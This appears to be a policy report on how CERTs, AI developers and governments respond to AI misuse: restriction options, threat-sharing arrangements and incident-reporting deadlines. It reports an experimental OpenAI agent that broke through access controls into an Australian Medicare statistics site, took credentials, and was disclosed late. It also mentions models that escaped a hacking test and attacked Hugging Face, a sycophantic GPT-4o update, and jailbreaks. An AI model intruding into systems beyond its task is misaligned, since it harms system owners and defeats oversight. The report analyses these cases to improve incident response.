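Facebook could restrict any account on its platform, but most national CERTs can't restrict anything outside their own networks. They warn, advise and coordinate, and the owner of a computer decides whether to disconnect it. Britain's NCSC works this way with private companies. But since 2021 an Australian minister has been able, as a last resort, to authorize the country's signals intelligence agency to intervene in the systems of critical infrastructure. In the United States, the FBI needed a court's permission in April 2021 before it deleted hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers whose owners had not acted on earlier warnings.

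When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knows of or reasonably suspects a serious threat, it can issue an emergency directive that federal civilian agencies must obey. Military and intelligence systems are exempt, and private companies can treat the directive as advice.

The SolarWinds case shows how quickly an emergency order can be issued. Russian intelligence hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organizations used to manage their networks. The security firm FireEye revealed this on Sunday, December 13, 2020. That night CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01, which told agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions immediately and to report by noon on Monday that they had done so. CISA did not wait to learn which agencies the hackers had entered. But the hackers had been distributing the code since March, so the directive was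 quick only when measured from the discovery. Switching Orion off also left open any other routes the hackers had made into a network. In January 2021, CISA ordered agencies that had run the affected versions to do forensic analysis and gave them until later that month to report.

A more recent directive shows why a report of compliance isn't enough. On September 25, 2025, CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03 about attacks on Cisco firewalls, which control traffic into a network. Agencies had until the end of the next day to check their devices for signs of a break-in and install updates. By September 30 they had to disconnect models that Cisco no longer supported, and by October 2 they had to send a full inventory. In November CISA announced that some devices that agencies had reported as "patched" were running versions that were still vulnerable. Staff had probably installed the wrong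 update in good faith.

No CERT could use this power to stop misuse of an AI model, since the model runs on the developer's systems. A directive could tell agencies to stop using a dangerous model, but it wouldn't affect a criminal using the same model against a hospital. The developer would have to stop the criminal. CISA's method is still worth copying inside a company. An order should name the exact versions or accounts it covers, give a deadline in hours and require evidence, such as a test showing that the blocked request now fails.

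### What an AI developer can do

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out the range of options for AI when there was very little public work on what to do after a dangerous model's release. It borrowed from cybersecurity and proposed five kinds of restriction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, limiting its capabilities or features, limiting what customers may use it for, and shutting it down. The table arranges the practical options from narrow to broad and adds rollback, which replaces a model with an earlier version.

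| Measure | Who loses something | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | One customer | Anthropic's 832 bans for cyber misuse in a year |
| Limit the rate of use | Heavy users | Daily and hourly caps, which developers already use to manage demand |
| Tighten a filter | Customers with legitimate requests that look suspicious | Anthropic's extra filters against weapons work, added with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
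| Withdraw a feature | Everyone who uses the feature | Google's pause on Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 |
| Roll back the model | Everyone who uses the new version | OpenAI's return to an older GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Shut the model down | Everyone | Microsoft's removal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day, after users taught it to post racist messages |

Developers have therefore used every level of response in the framework, although some of the examples predate it and the later ones may not have been prompted by it. They have also added intermediate options. In February 2026, OpenAI began sending some requests that looked like risky hacking work to a less capable model instead of refusing them or banning the customer. A security tester whose request is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer, which is much less disruptive than losing an account.

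O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which people use a model's agents to destabilize a small country and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company responds by restoring an earlier hourly limit on requests, but exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It warns its other safety-critical customers and helps them switch to another system. The exemption only works if someone has drawn up the list of exempt customers beforehand. The framework also recommends that contracts tell customers that the developer may restrict the service in an emergency, so that lawyers don't have to settle the question during the emergency.

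None of these measures works on a model whose weights the developer has released publicly, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework.

### Five days for GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback shows how fast a company can withdraw a model when it wants to. In April 2025, an update to the model behind ChatGPT made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Nobody was misusing the model, so this was a defect rather than an attack. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a May 2, 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

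The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It spent two days watching how people used the model and reading their complaints. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

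The full correction took about five days from the start of the release and about two from when OpenAI recognized the problem, so recognition was the slowest part. The partial fix took only hours. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good. A rollback that takes a day is also too slow for a three-hour cloud takeover. For such attacks, a developer needs measures it can apply in minutes, such as suspending a key or changing a filter.

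### More than two weeks for Grok

With the Grok abuse in plain view, the following dates show how xAI and its sister company X responded while regulators applied pressure.

| Date (2026) | xAI and X | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | | India gives X 72 hours to report what it has done |
| By January 4 | X warns that users who make illegal images will face the same penalties as those who upload them | |
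| January 5 | | Ofcom contacts X |
| January 8 | | The European Commission orders X to preserve documents about Grok |
| January 9 | Grok limits image generation on X to paying subscribers | |
| January 10–11 | | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| January 12 | | Ofcom opens an investigation |
| January 14 | X announces a block on editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for all users | California opens an investigation |
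| January 16 | | California's attorney general demands that xAI stop |
| January 26 | | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

X's first step was aimed at users and left the tool unchanged. The second limited the tool to paying users, and the British prime minister's office objected that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Only the third step addressed the function that caused the harm, and the companies could have started with it. At the peak rate of about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, each day of delay meant around 160,000 more.

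In the first days, regulators could do little beyond sending letters and setting deadlines. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block access, after about ten days, and they blocked all of Grok. This was the broadest measure available, and it also cut off people who were using the chatbot for homework. A regulator can't switch off a single feature in a company's software, so a narrow remedy within hours depends on the company having one ready.

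### When to act before the facts are in

In most cases, suspected misuse is less obvious than it was with Grok, so someone must decide whether to restrict the customer now or check the facts first. The rule for pausing an internal test was to weigh a fixed loss from pausing against the damage a pause could prevent. If a restriction is easy to reverse, the team can instead compare the harm from each hour of restriction with the harm from each hour of waiting.

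Let p be the probability that the misuse is real. Let h be the harm per hour if it is real and nobody stops it, and let c be the cost per hour of a restriction that turns out to be needless. An hour of waiting then has an expected cost of p × h, and an hour of restriction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Acting first is better when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + h).

The time needed to check doesn't affect the threshold, because the harm and the cost of a restriction both grow in proportion to it. If the harm is nine times the cost of a mistaken restriction (h = 9c), the threshold is c / 10c, or 10%. The team should then act even though it will be wrong in up to nine cases out of ten. If the restriction costs 99 times as much as the harm (c = 99h), the threshold is 99%, and the team should be almost certain before it acts.

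The rule favors narrow measures because they have a smaller c. Suppose an attacker is doing $9,000 of damage an hour. Suspending the one suspicious account might cost an innocent customer $1,000 an hour, so the threshold is 10%. Tightening a filter for everyone might cost $3,000 an hour, which raises the threshold to 25%. The threshold would be 90% for withdrawing a popular feature at $81,000 an hour, and 99% for shutting down the whole model at $891,000 an hour. Early in an investigation, the evidence may be strong enough only to suspend the account. The team can do that at once and move to broader measures if the attack continues or the evidence improves.

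The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The restriction costs nothing if the misuse is real.** This is roughly true when the only person affected is the attacker. But if a developer withdraws a feature, its innocent users lose it either way. Counting their loss in both cases brings back the form of the rule for pausing a test, p > c / h, and then no level of certainty would justify the last two measures in the example.
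- **The measure works.** If an attacker has spare accounts and a suspension prevents only half the harm, the threshold in the first example rises from 10% to about 18%.
- **Harm builds up steadily.** One answer about how to make a pathogen more dangerous could do all its damage at once. The model has to withhold such an answer before anyone investigates.
- **The measure is truly reversible.** Restoring a hospital's access doesn't undo what happened to a patient while the system was down. Deleting a customer's data isn't reversible at all.

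Since p, h and c will be guesses, a developer can work through typical cases in advance and turn the results into standing permissions. An analyst on duty could suspend an account or limit its rate of use for a few hours without asking anyone. A duty manager could tighten a filter or withdraw a minor feature. Rolling back or shutting down a model would need approval from a senior executive, or from a named deputy when that person is unavailable.

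Each permission also needs a rule for ending the measure. A suspension should lapse after a few hours unless someone reviews the case and renews it, because delay harms a customer who has done nothing wrong. A restriction that responds to a wider threat should stay until somebody has checked that the threat itself has gone. In December 2020, Facebook checked only that the number of bad posts had fallen before lifting its restrictions.

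## Sharing warnings between companies, governments and outsiders

A customer suspended by one AI developer can open an account with a competitor the same day. Unless someone warns the competitor, it has to discover the misuse itself. The warning is most useful early, before anyone has established who the attacker is or how many victims there are. CERTs have conventions for sharing uncertain information like this. Election teams tried to share warnings about false claims about voting in a similar way, and the resulting dispute reached the US Supreme Court.

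### Labels, trusted contacts and sector centers

People often hold back an early warning because they can't control where it goes next. The attacker may hear of it, or a victim's name may reach the press. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) addresses this by having senders label each message to show how widely it may be shared. FIRST, the forum of response teams, maintains the standard and released the current version in 2022.

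| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it, such as those in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need the warning to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the warning more widely than the label allows has to ask first. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores one is unlikely to get the next warning. An AI developer could use the labels as they are. For example, it might send two competitors an AMBER+STRICT message at 3 a.m. saying that it is about 60% sure a certain group is attacking hospitals and that it will write again by noon.

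A label on a warning works only if the people who receive it follow it. A team that wants to join FIRST needs existing members to vouch for it, so a duty officer who calls a member team in another country has some reason to trust a stranger who answers. Politics can break these ties. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Companies in one industry also pool warnings through information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, which the US government began to encourage in 1998. Banks set up one of the first. An ISAC can remove the attacked company's name before it alerts the others, which makes it easier for competitors to be frank. The Trump administration called for an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also argues for bringing AI companies into threat sharing with the government.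 CNAS points out that Anthropic's own monitoring caught the Chinese espionage campaign, so the first warning had to come from the company.

### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, tested all these channels at once. Log4j is a free component that records what a program does, and thousands of products written in Java contain it. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to record one short line of text, which they could type into a login box or a chat window.

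| Date (2021) | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 24 | Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j |
| December 9 | Working attack code appears in public, and attacks surge |
| December 10 | Apache has a fixed version out; CISA adds the flaw to its list of those under active attack |
| December 11 | CISA's director publicly urges companies to act and announces a joint group with industry |
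| December 13–14 | CISA briefs operators of critical infrastructure; Apache issues a second version because the first fix was incomplete |
| December 17 | CISA issues an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies |
| December 18 | Apache issues a third version, for a related flaw |
| December 22 | Agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand publish joint advice |

For two weeks, only the few people who could write a fix had the warning. Once the attack code was public, secrecy no longer protected anyone, and the agencies warned everyone. They didn't yet know how many systems were vulnerable and had to change their advice twice in about a week, but this was clearly better than waiting until the advice was final.

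The internet company Cloudflare later found traces of attacks from December 1, during the private phase and eight days before the exploit code was published. In the public phase, many organizations didn't know which of their products contained Log4j. The Dutch national cybersecurity center put a list of affected products online and let outsiders add to it, and CISA kept a similar list. A single agency working alone would have needed far longer to compile either list.

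The Cyber Safety Review Board examined the episode in 2022 and knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure. That is encouraging, but its evidence wouldn't include attacks that victims never noticed or never reported. China's industry ministry reportedly suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Chen had done what security researchers normally expect of each other, and engineers who fear a similar reaction may hesitate to warn a foreign software project.

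The closest AI equivalent to the Log4j flaw is a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that works on several companies' models. The developers should hear about it first, because only they can block it. Customers can't fix a model that runs on somebody else's computers, so a public warning is less urgent than it was for Log4j, unless the jailbreak also lets an attacker turn a customer's own agents against that customer.

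### Warnings that machines can read

Software can act on some warnings without a person reading them. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, and a firewall can block that address as soon as the indicator arrives. Since 2016 CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that sends indicators straight to participants' security software.

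The number of indicators the service shares can be misleading. According to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), that number rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. Most of the increase came from one company that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection. Two years earlier, the total had fallen from 9.9 million to about 810,000 after a single federal partner left. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The service costs $1 million a month, or around $114,000 a year per participant.

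Participants who spoke to the inspector general found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached gave any feedback. AI developers who build a similar feed should measure how many recipients act on a warning, and how fast, before they count the warnings sent. The feed would suit facts that need little interpretation, such as a stolen API key or the address of an attacker-controlled server. A suspicion that a customer is lying about being a security tester should go to a person, who can ask questions.

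### Election contacts in the United States and Europe

By 2020, CISA, the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were meeting monthly with the large platforms about the election, and more often as the vote approached. Nine companies and organizations, including Facebook, Google, Twitter and Reddit, acknowledged the meetings in a joint statement that August. The meetings mostly covered general threats, and the agencies sent specific warnings separately. The FBI told platforms about accounts it linked to foreign governments, while CISA forwarded reports from state and local election officials, a practice it called "switchboarding".

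An FBI tip led to one clear success in September 2020, when Facebook and Twitter removed accounts belonging to Peace Data, a fake left-wing news site run by people connected to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The site's audience was still small, and the platforms could check the tip against their own data before acting. General warnings were harder to use well. For example, the FBI's warnings about a possible leak made the companies quicker to suspect the Hunter Biden laptop story.

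The European Union has a more formal channel, the Rapid Response System, which runs for a limited period around an election under the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Fact-checkers and civil society groups that have signed the code can flag urgent posts, accounts or trends to the platforms, which assess them under their own rules.

The system was in use around Romania's presidential election in November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, won the first round on November 24 after a surge on TikTok. On December 4 Romania's president declassified intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign that involved about 25,000 TikTok accounts. Two days later the constitutional court annulled the election. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok on December 17.

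A channel for urgent flags can get a suspicious account reviewed within hours, but it can't supply evidence strong enough to overturn an election. It was poorly suited to this case because many of the videos were unremarkable individually, and the important questions were who had paid for them and why they spread so widely. The facts were still disputed afterward. The Romanian news outlet Snoop reported that a rival party, the National Liberals, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. In February 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published documents in which TikTok told the Commission that it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts tied to his campaign.

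### The censorship objection

The US Constitution forbids the government to suppress lawful speech. Critics of the election contacts argue that officials evaded this limit by asking companies to suppress speech for them. They say a request from an agency that can investigate or regulate a company carries a threat, even if it is politely worded. People whose posts are removed usually don't learn that an official was involved, so they can't challenge the official's involvement.

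Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals made this argument in a 2022 lawsuit, mainly over posts about Covid-19 and elections. In July 2023 a federal judge barred many officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech, and an appeals court later narrowed the order. The Supreme Court threw out the order by six to three in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek it because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had caused the restrictions on their posts, or that this was likely to happen again. The three dissenters thought that White House pressure on Facebook was plainly unconstitutional.

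Both sides tend to overstate this ruling. The Court did not decide whether the contacts were lawful or where persuasion becomes coercion in such cases. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not punish someone's speech by threatening the company.

The contacts largely stopped anyway. Meta said in November 2023 that it had received no federal warnings about foreign election interference since July, the month of the first court order. In early 2025 President Trump signed an order against federal "censorship", the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. The lawsuit ended in March 2026 with a settlement in which the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA accepted a ten-year ban on threatening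 social media companies to get the plaintiffs' protected speech removed.

A House subcommittee led by Jim Jordan, a Republican, also investigated the outside researchers. It subpoenaed Stanford University for the Election Integrity Partnership's tickets and published a report in November 2023 that described the Partnership as a way for the government to launder its requests. It cited the Partnership's contacts with CISA and the role of the federally funded Center for Internet Security, which passed on officials' reports. Conservative activists also sued the researchers. In 2024 Stanford let the contracts of several leading staff at its Internet Observatory lapse, and the Partnership did no work on that year's election. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory and said its other work would continue.

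Defenders reply that the platforms often refused. Platforms took no visible action on about two-thirds of the links in the Partnership's tickets, and an FBI agent testified that they acted on roughly half of the bureau's flags. CISA also forwarded reports with a notice that it wasn't asking for any particular action and would not reward or punish a company for its decision. This is good evidence against the claim that officials controlled the platforms, but weaker evidence against the claim that they pressured them, because a company that refuses half of an agency's requests may still have granted some of the others out of fear. Nobody could check this at the time, since no agency published its flags.

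### Flags sent to AI developers

Governments will also want to send flags to AI developers, and some will be urgent. If a national CERT finds that an intruder in a hospital's network is using a particular API key, it should be able to tell the developer at once. But a government could also use the same channel to complain that a chatbot says unflattering things about a minister.

A narrow scope would exclude the second message. Agencies could use the channel only to report conduct such as break-ins, fraud, child sexual abuse material or help with weapons, and would have to attach evidence. They could not use it to report opinions or false statements about politics. This would leave some influence operations in a gray area. An agency could report that a foreign intelligence service runs an account, for example, but not that the account's articles are misleading.

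The developer should also make the decision alone, under its published rules. This is harder to guarantee for AI than for social media because governments have so much power over AI companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports of a jailbreak, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). A company in that position will find it hard to treat any official's request as optional. The agency that sends flags should therefore have no say over export licenses, model releases or government contracts, and each flag should carry a notice like CISA's.

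Logs of official flags matter more for AI incidents than they did for elections, because anyone could see that a tweet had vanished, but only the owner of a chatbot account can see that it has been suspended. Every three months, developers could publish how many flags each agency sent, on what subject, and how often the company acted. Full records could go to an independent auditor immediately and to the public after a delay, so that publication doesn't alert an attacker during an investigation. The customer should eventually learn that an official flag played a part and have a way to appeal. This needn't slow the response, since the developer can write the log entry while it checks the account.

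### Legal protection for sharing

The speech dispute has also held up the main US law on sharing cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share threat information with each other or the government under its terms. It exempts that information from disclosure laws and requires companies to remove personal details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

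The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the current extension expires on December 11, 2026. The February renewal applied retroactively to September 30, 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but a lawyer advising a company during a lapse could not have counted on retroactive coverage.

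A long renewal of the information sharing law has support in both parties. The House put a ten-year extension into its annual defense bill, but the Senate version has none, as Starks (2026) notes in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not accept a long extension without a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its acronym, CISA.

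It's unclear how much harm the lapses have done. In a November letter, 35 business groups argued that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange intelligence, had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), but he suspected that legal uncertainty had put off newcomers. If he is right, AI developers may be more affected than security firms, because many developers are only starting to share.

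The law's wording is a problem for AI even when the law is in force. It doesn't mention AI, and Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share but would benefit from an update. Because the law concerns threats to computer systems, it probably protects a developer that warns a competitor about a stolen credential, but probably not one that warns about a customer who seeks help with a virus that infects people or who makes sexual images of children. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in November 2026 that fear of liability is a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, and included long-term protection among its 16 options for policymakers.

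### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest Western developers have not waited for Congress. Under the Forum's voluntary agreement of March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information in three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data, other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | People or methods aimed at breaking into frontier models or manipulating them |
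| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or to act on its own |

Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement, recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The nine permitted uses include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, and preparing incident response plans. These limits keep a company from searching a competitor's warning for commercial secrets. The Forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law.

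The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. It doesn't say how many warnings were shared or how quickly they arrived, and it gives no example of a warning that stopped an attack. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the agreement works within hours or mainly helps research teams exchange findings over months. The permitted use for incident response refers to preparing countermeasures "in advance", which suggests the slower exchange.

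The categories also leave a gap around ordinary misuse. They would cover a jailbreak that an extortion gang used. But because the definition of threats concerns attacks on the models themselves, it is less clear that a member could share the gang's payment details and tell the others it had just banned the gang for robbing a software company. Influence campaigns and sexual images of real people seem to fall outside the agreement altogether. The listed members don't include xAI, the maker of Grok, or any Chinese developer. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments. A sensible addition would be a channel for live cases, with TLP labels, a duty officer at each company and a one-hour target for the first reply.

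### Responders locked out of the models

Responders sometimes need a model's help more than they need a warning. After Hugging Face discovered the break-in of July 2026, its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

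The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Refusals did not hinder the attack, because OpenAI had reduced them for the hacking test its models escaped from.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, took the case as proof that limits on American models only make the country less competitive. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argued that defenders need such models because they can't stop to ask permission during an attack. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models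 is hurting security. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, similarly complains that restrictions slow incident response.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. Dropping the safeguards for anyone who claims to be a defender would be a mistake. The spies who misused Claude made that same claim, so developers have to check who the user is before an emergency.

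OpenAI already had a program that gives security teams more capable tools, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described in May, two months before the attack. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the program only after the break-in. OpenAI's October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urges governments to help give defenders access to advanced AI.

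Anthropic has the most detailed public rules. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. Organizations and individuals can apply with proof of identity and basic security measures. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, down from seven business days in an earlier version of the program's page. Approved users may still get some refusals.

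Although two days is quick for a background check, it is far too slow for someone under attack. A firm that investigates breaches for clients must wait about another week because it needs separate approval for outside work. The program also requires most users to let Anthropic retain their data, a serious drawback for a responder whose evidence contains a victim's passwords.

Hospitals, banks and response firms should therefore apply now and test their access on realistic attack logs before they need it. Most victims won't have done this, so developers could approve national CERTs and established response firms in advance and let them sponsor victims by phone. A sponsored victim would get access within the hour and keep it for a few days. Anthropic already accepts full membership in FIRST as evidence when a testing firm applies for its middle tier. Developers could accept the same credential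 on an emergency line, as long as they call the team back on a number they already have.

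## Deadlines for telling governments and the public

Developers usually warn competitors voluntarily, but they increasingly have a legal duty to tell governments about an incident. That duty comes with a reporting clock, a deadline counted from a defined moment, such as when the incident is discovered. The main clocks range from six hours to 15 days, and the shortest come from cybersecurity law, not AI law.

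### Six clocks compared

Three of the rules in the table cover cybersecurity. NIS2 is the European Union's directive for essential services and other important organizations, CIRCIA is a 2022 US law on critical infrastructure, and CERT-In is India's national CERT. The other three cover frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act.

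| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts when | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or loss to the organization or considerable damage to others | The organization becomes aware of it | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that | The national CSIRT or another authority | Yes, through national laws, which some countries adopted late |
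| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure operator, or a ransom payment | The operator reasonably believes the incident happened, or pays | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Only if CISA's final rule has taken effect; CISA had postponed it to May 2026 |
| CERT-In rule | Any of 20 listed types of incident, including attacks on AI systems | The organization notices the incident or hears of it | 6 hours | CERT-In | Yes, since June 2022 |
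| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | The developer discovers it | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same incidents as SB 53 | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No, it starts on January 1, 2027 |
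| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident that involves the company's model | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for companies that signed it |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, companies that sign the code must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

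Neither group of laws requires a developer to report most live misuse. The cybersecurity rules mainly bind the organization under attack. If a developer sees a customer copying a hospital's records, NIS2 puts the duty to report on the hospital, which may not know about the copying. The American AI laws bind the developer, but they cover catastrophes, injuries and models that deceive their makers. An extortion gang that uses a model to rob a software company would probably not trigger either of them.

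The EU code is broader, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and harm to fundamental rights. The Grok images might have counted as such harm, but a report due in 15 days could have reached the AI Office at about the time X restricted the feature. Other cases are hard to classify. When OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki, for example, the incident was neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

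When the clock starts can matter as much as how many hours it allows. All six clocks start with some form of knowledge, so a company that looks less carefully has longer to report. A company can also argue that it did not "discover" an incident until its lawyers had agreed on what to call it. New York's wording leaves the least room for this argument, because facts that support a reasonable belief are enough to start the clock. A developer could remove the doubt by starting its own clock when an analyst first marks a case as probably real.

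### An agent in a Medicare website

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent struggled to find the figures, it first tried and failed to get around the access controls of a national health statistics agency. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. (Some accounts use the California date, June 18.) Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's statement that nobody had authorized this. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

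Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the responsible minister tabled in Australia's parliament on November 23, document much of what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and training runs, and by August 12 its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion internally. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

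The agency's "daily sweep" found the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived, so the previous day's sweep had apparently missed it or not happened. On Monday the agency's security staff began checking whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre heard the same day (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24.

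| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record (June 19 to August 12) | 54 days | Mainly OpenAI, though Services Australia's own monitoring also missed the agent |
| From the record to the email (August 12 to September 10) | 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office (September 10 to about September 19) | 9 days | The Australian government |
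| From there to the public announcement (to September 24) | About 5 days | The Australian government |

OpenAI therefore knew about the intrusion for 29 days before it sent the email, about three times as long as the government then took to tell its own senior officials. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called its use of a public mailbox unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The complaint about the mailbox is fair, but the government had published the address and was responsible for reading what was sent there.

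The nine days probably did little extra damage, because the agent had left in June and the website held statistics, not patient files. They would have mattered much more if a criminal had still been inside. The prime minister doesn't need to hear about every website flaw within hours, but the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute needed to hear about this break-in early, because an agent that had broken into one government site might have tried others. In fact, OpenAI's agents had also visited two state agencies' systems, where they retrieved internal settings as well as statistics.

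OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on the company's statement and the Guardian's reporting. The company apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, where OpenAI conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports.

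Despite the wait, the account was inaccurate. The September 10 email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the September 28 statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This was perhaps the most urgent fact for Services Australia, because a stolen password or key stays useful until somebody changes it.

It's doubtful that any of the six rules obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. Nobody was hurt, the model was an internal one that OpenAI had not released, and the victim was outside the EU, the United States and India. But suppose each deadline had applied and had started on August 12:

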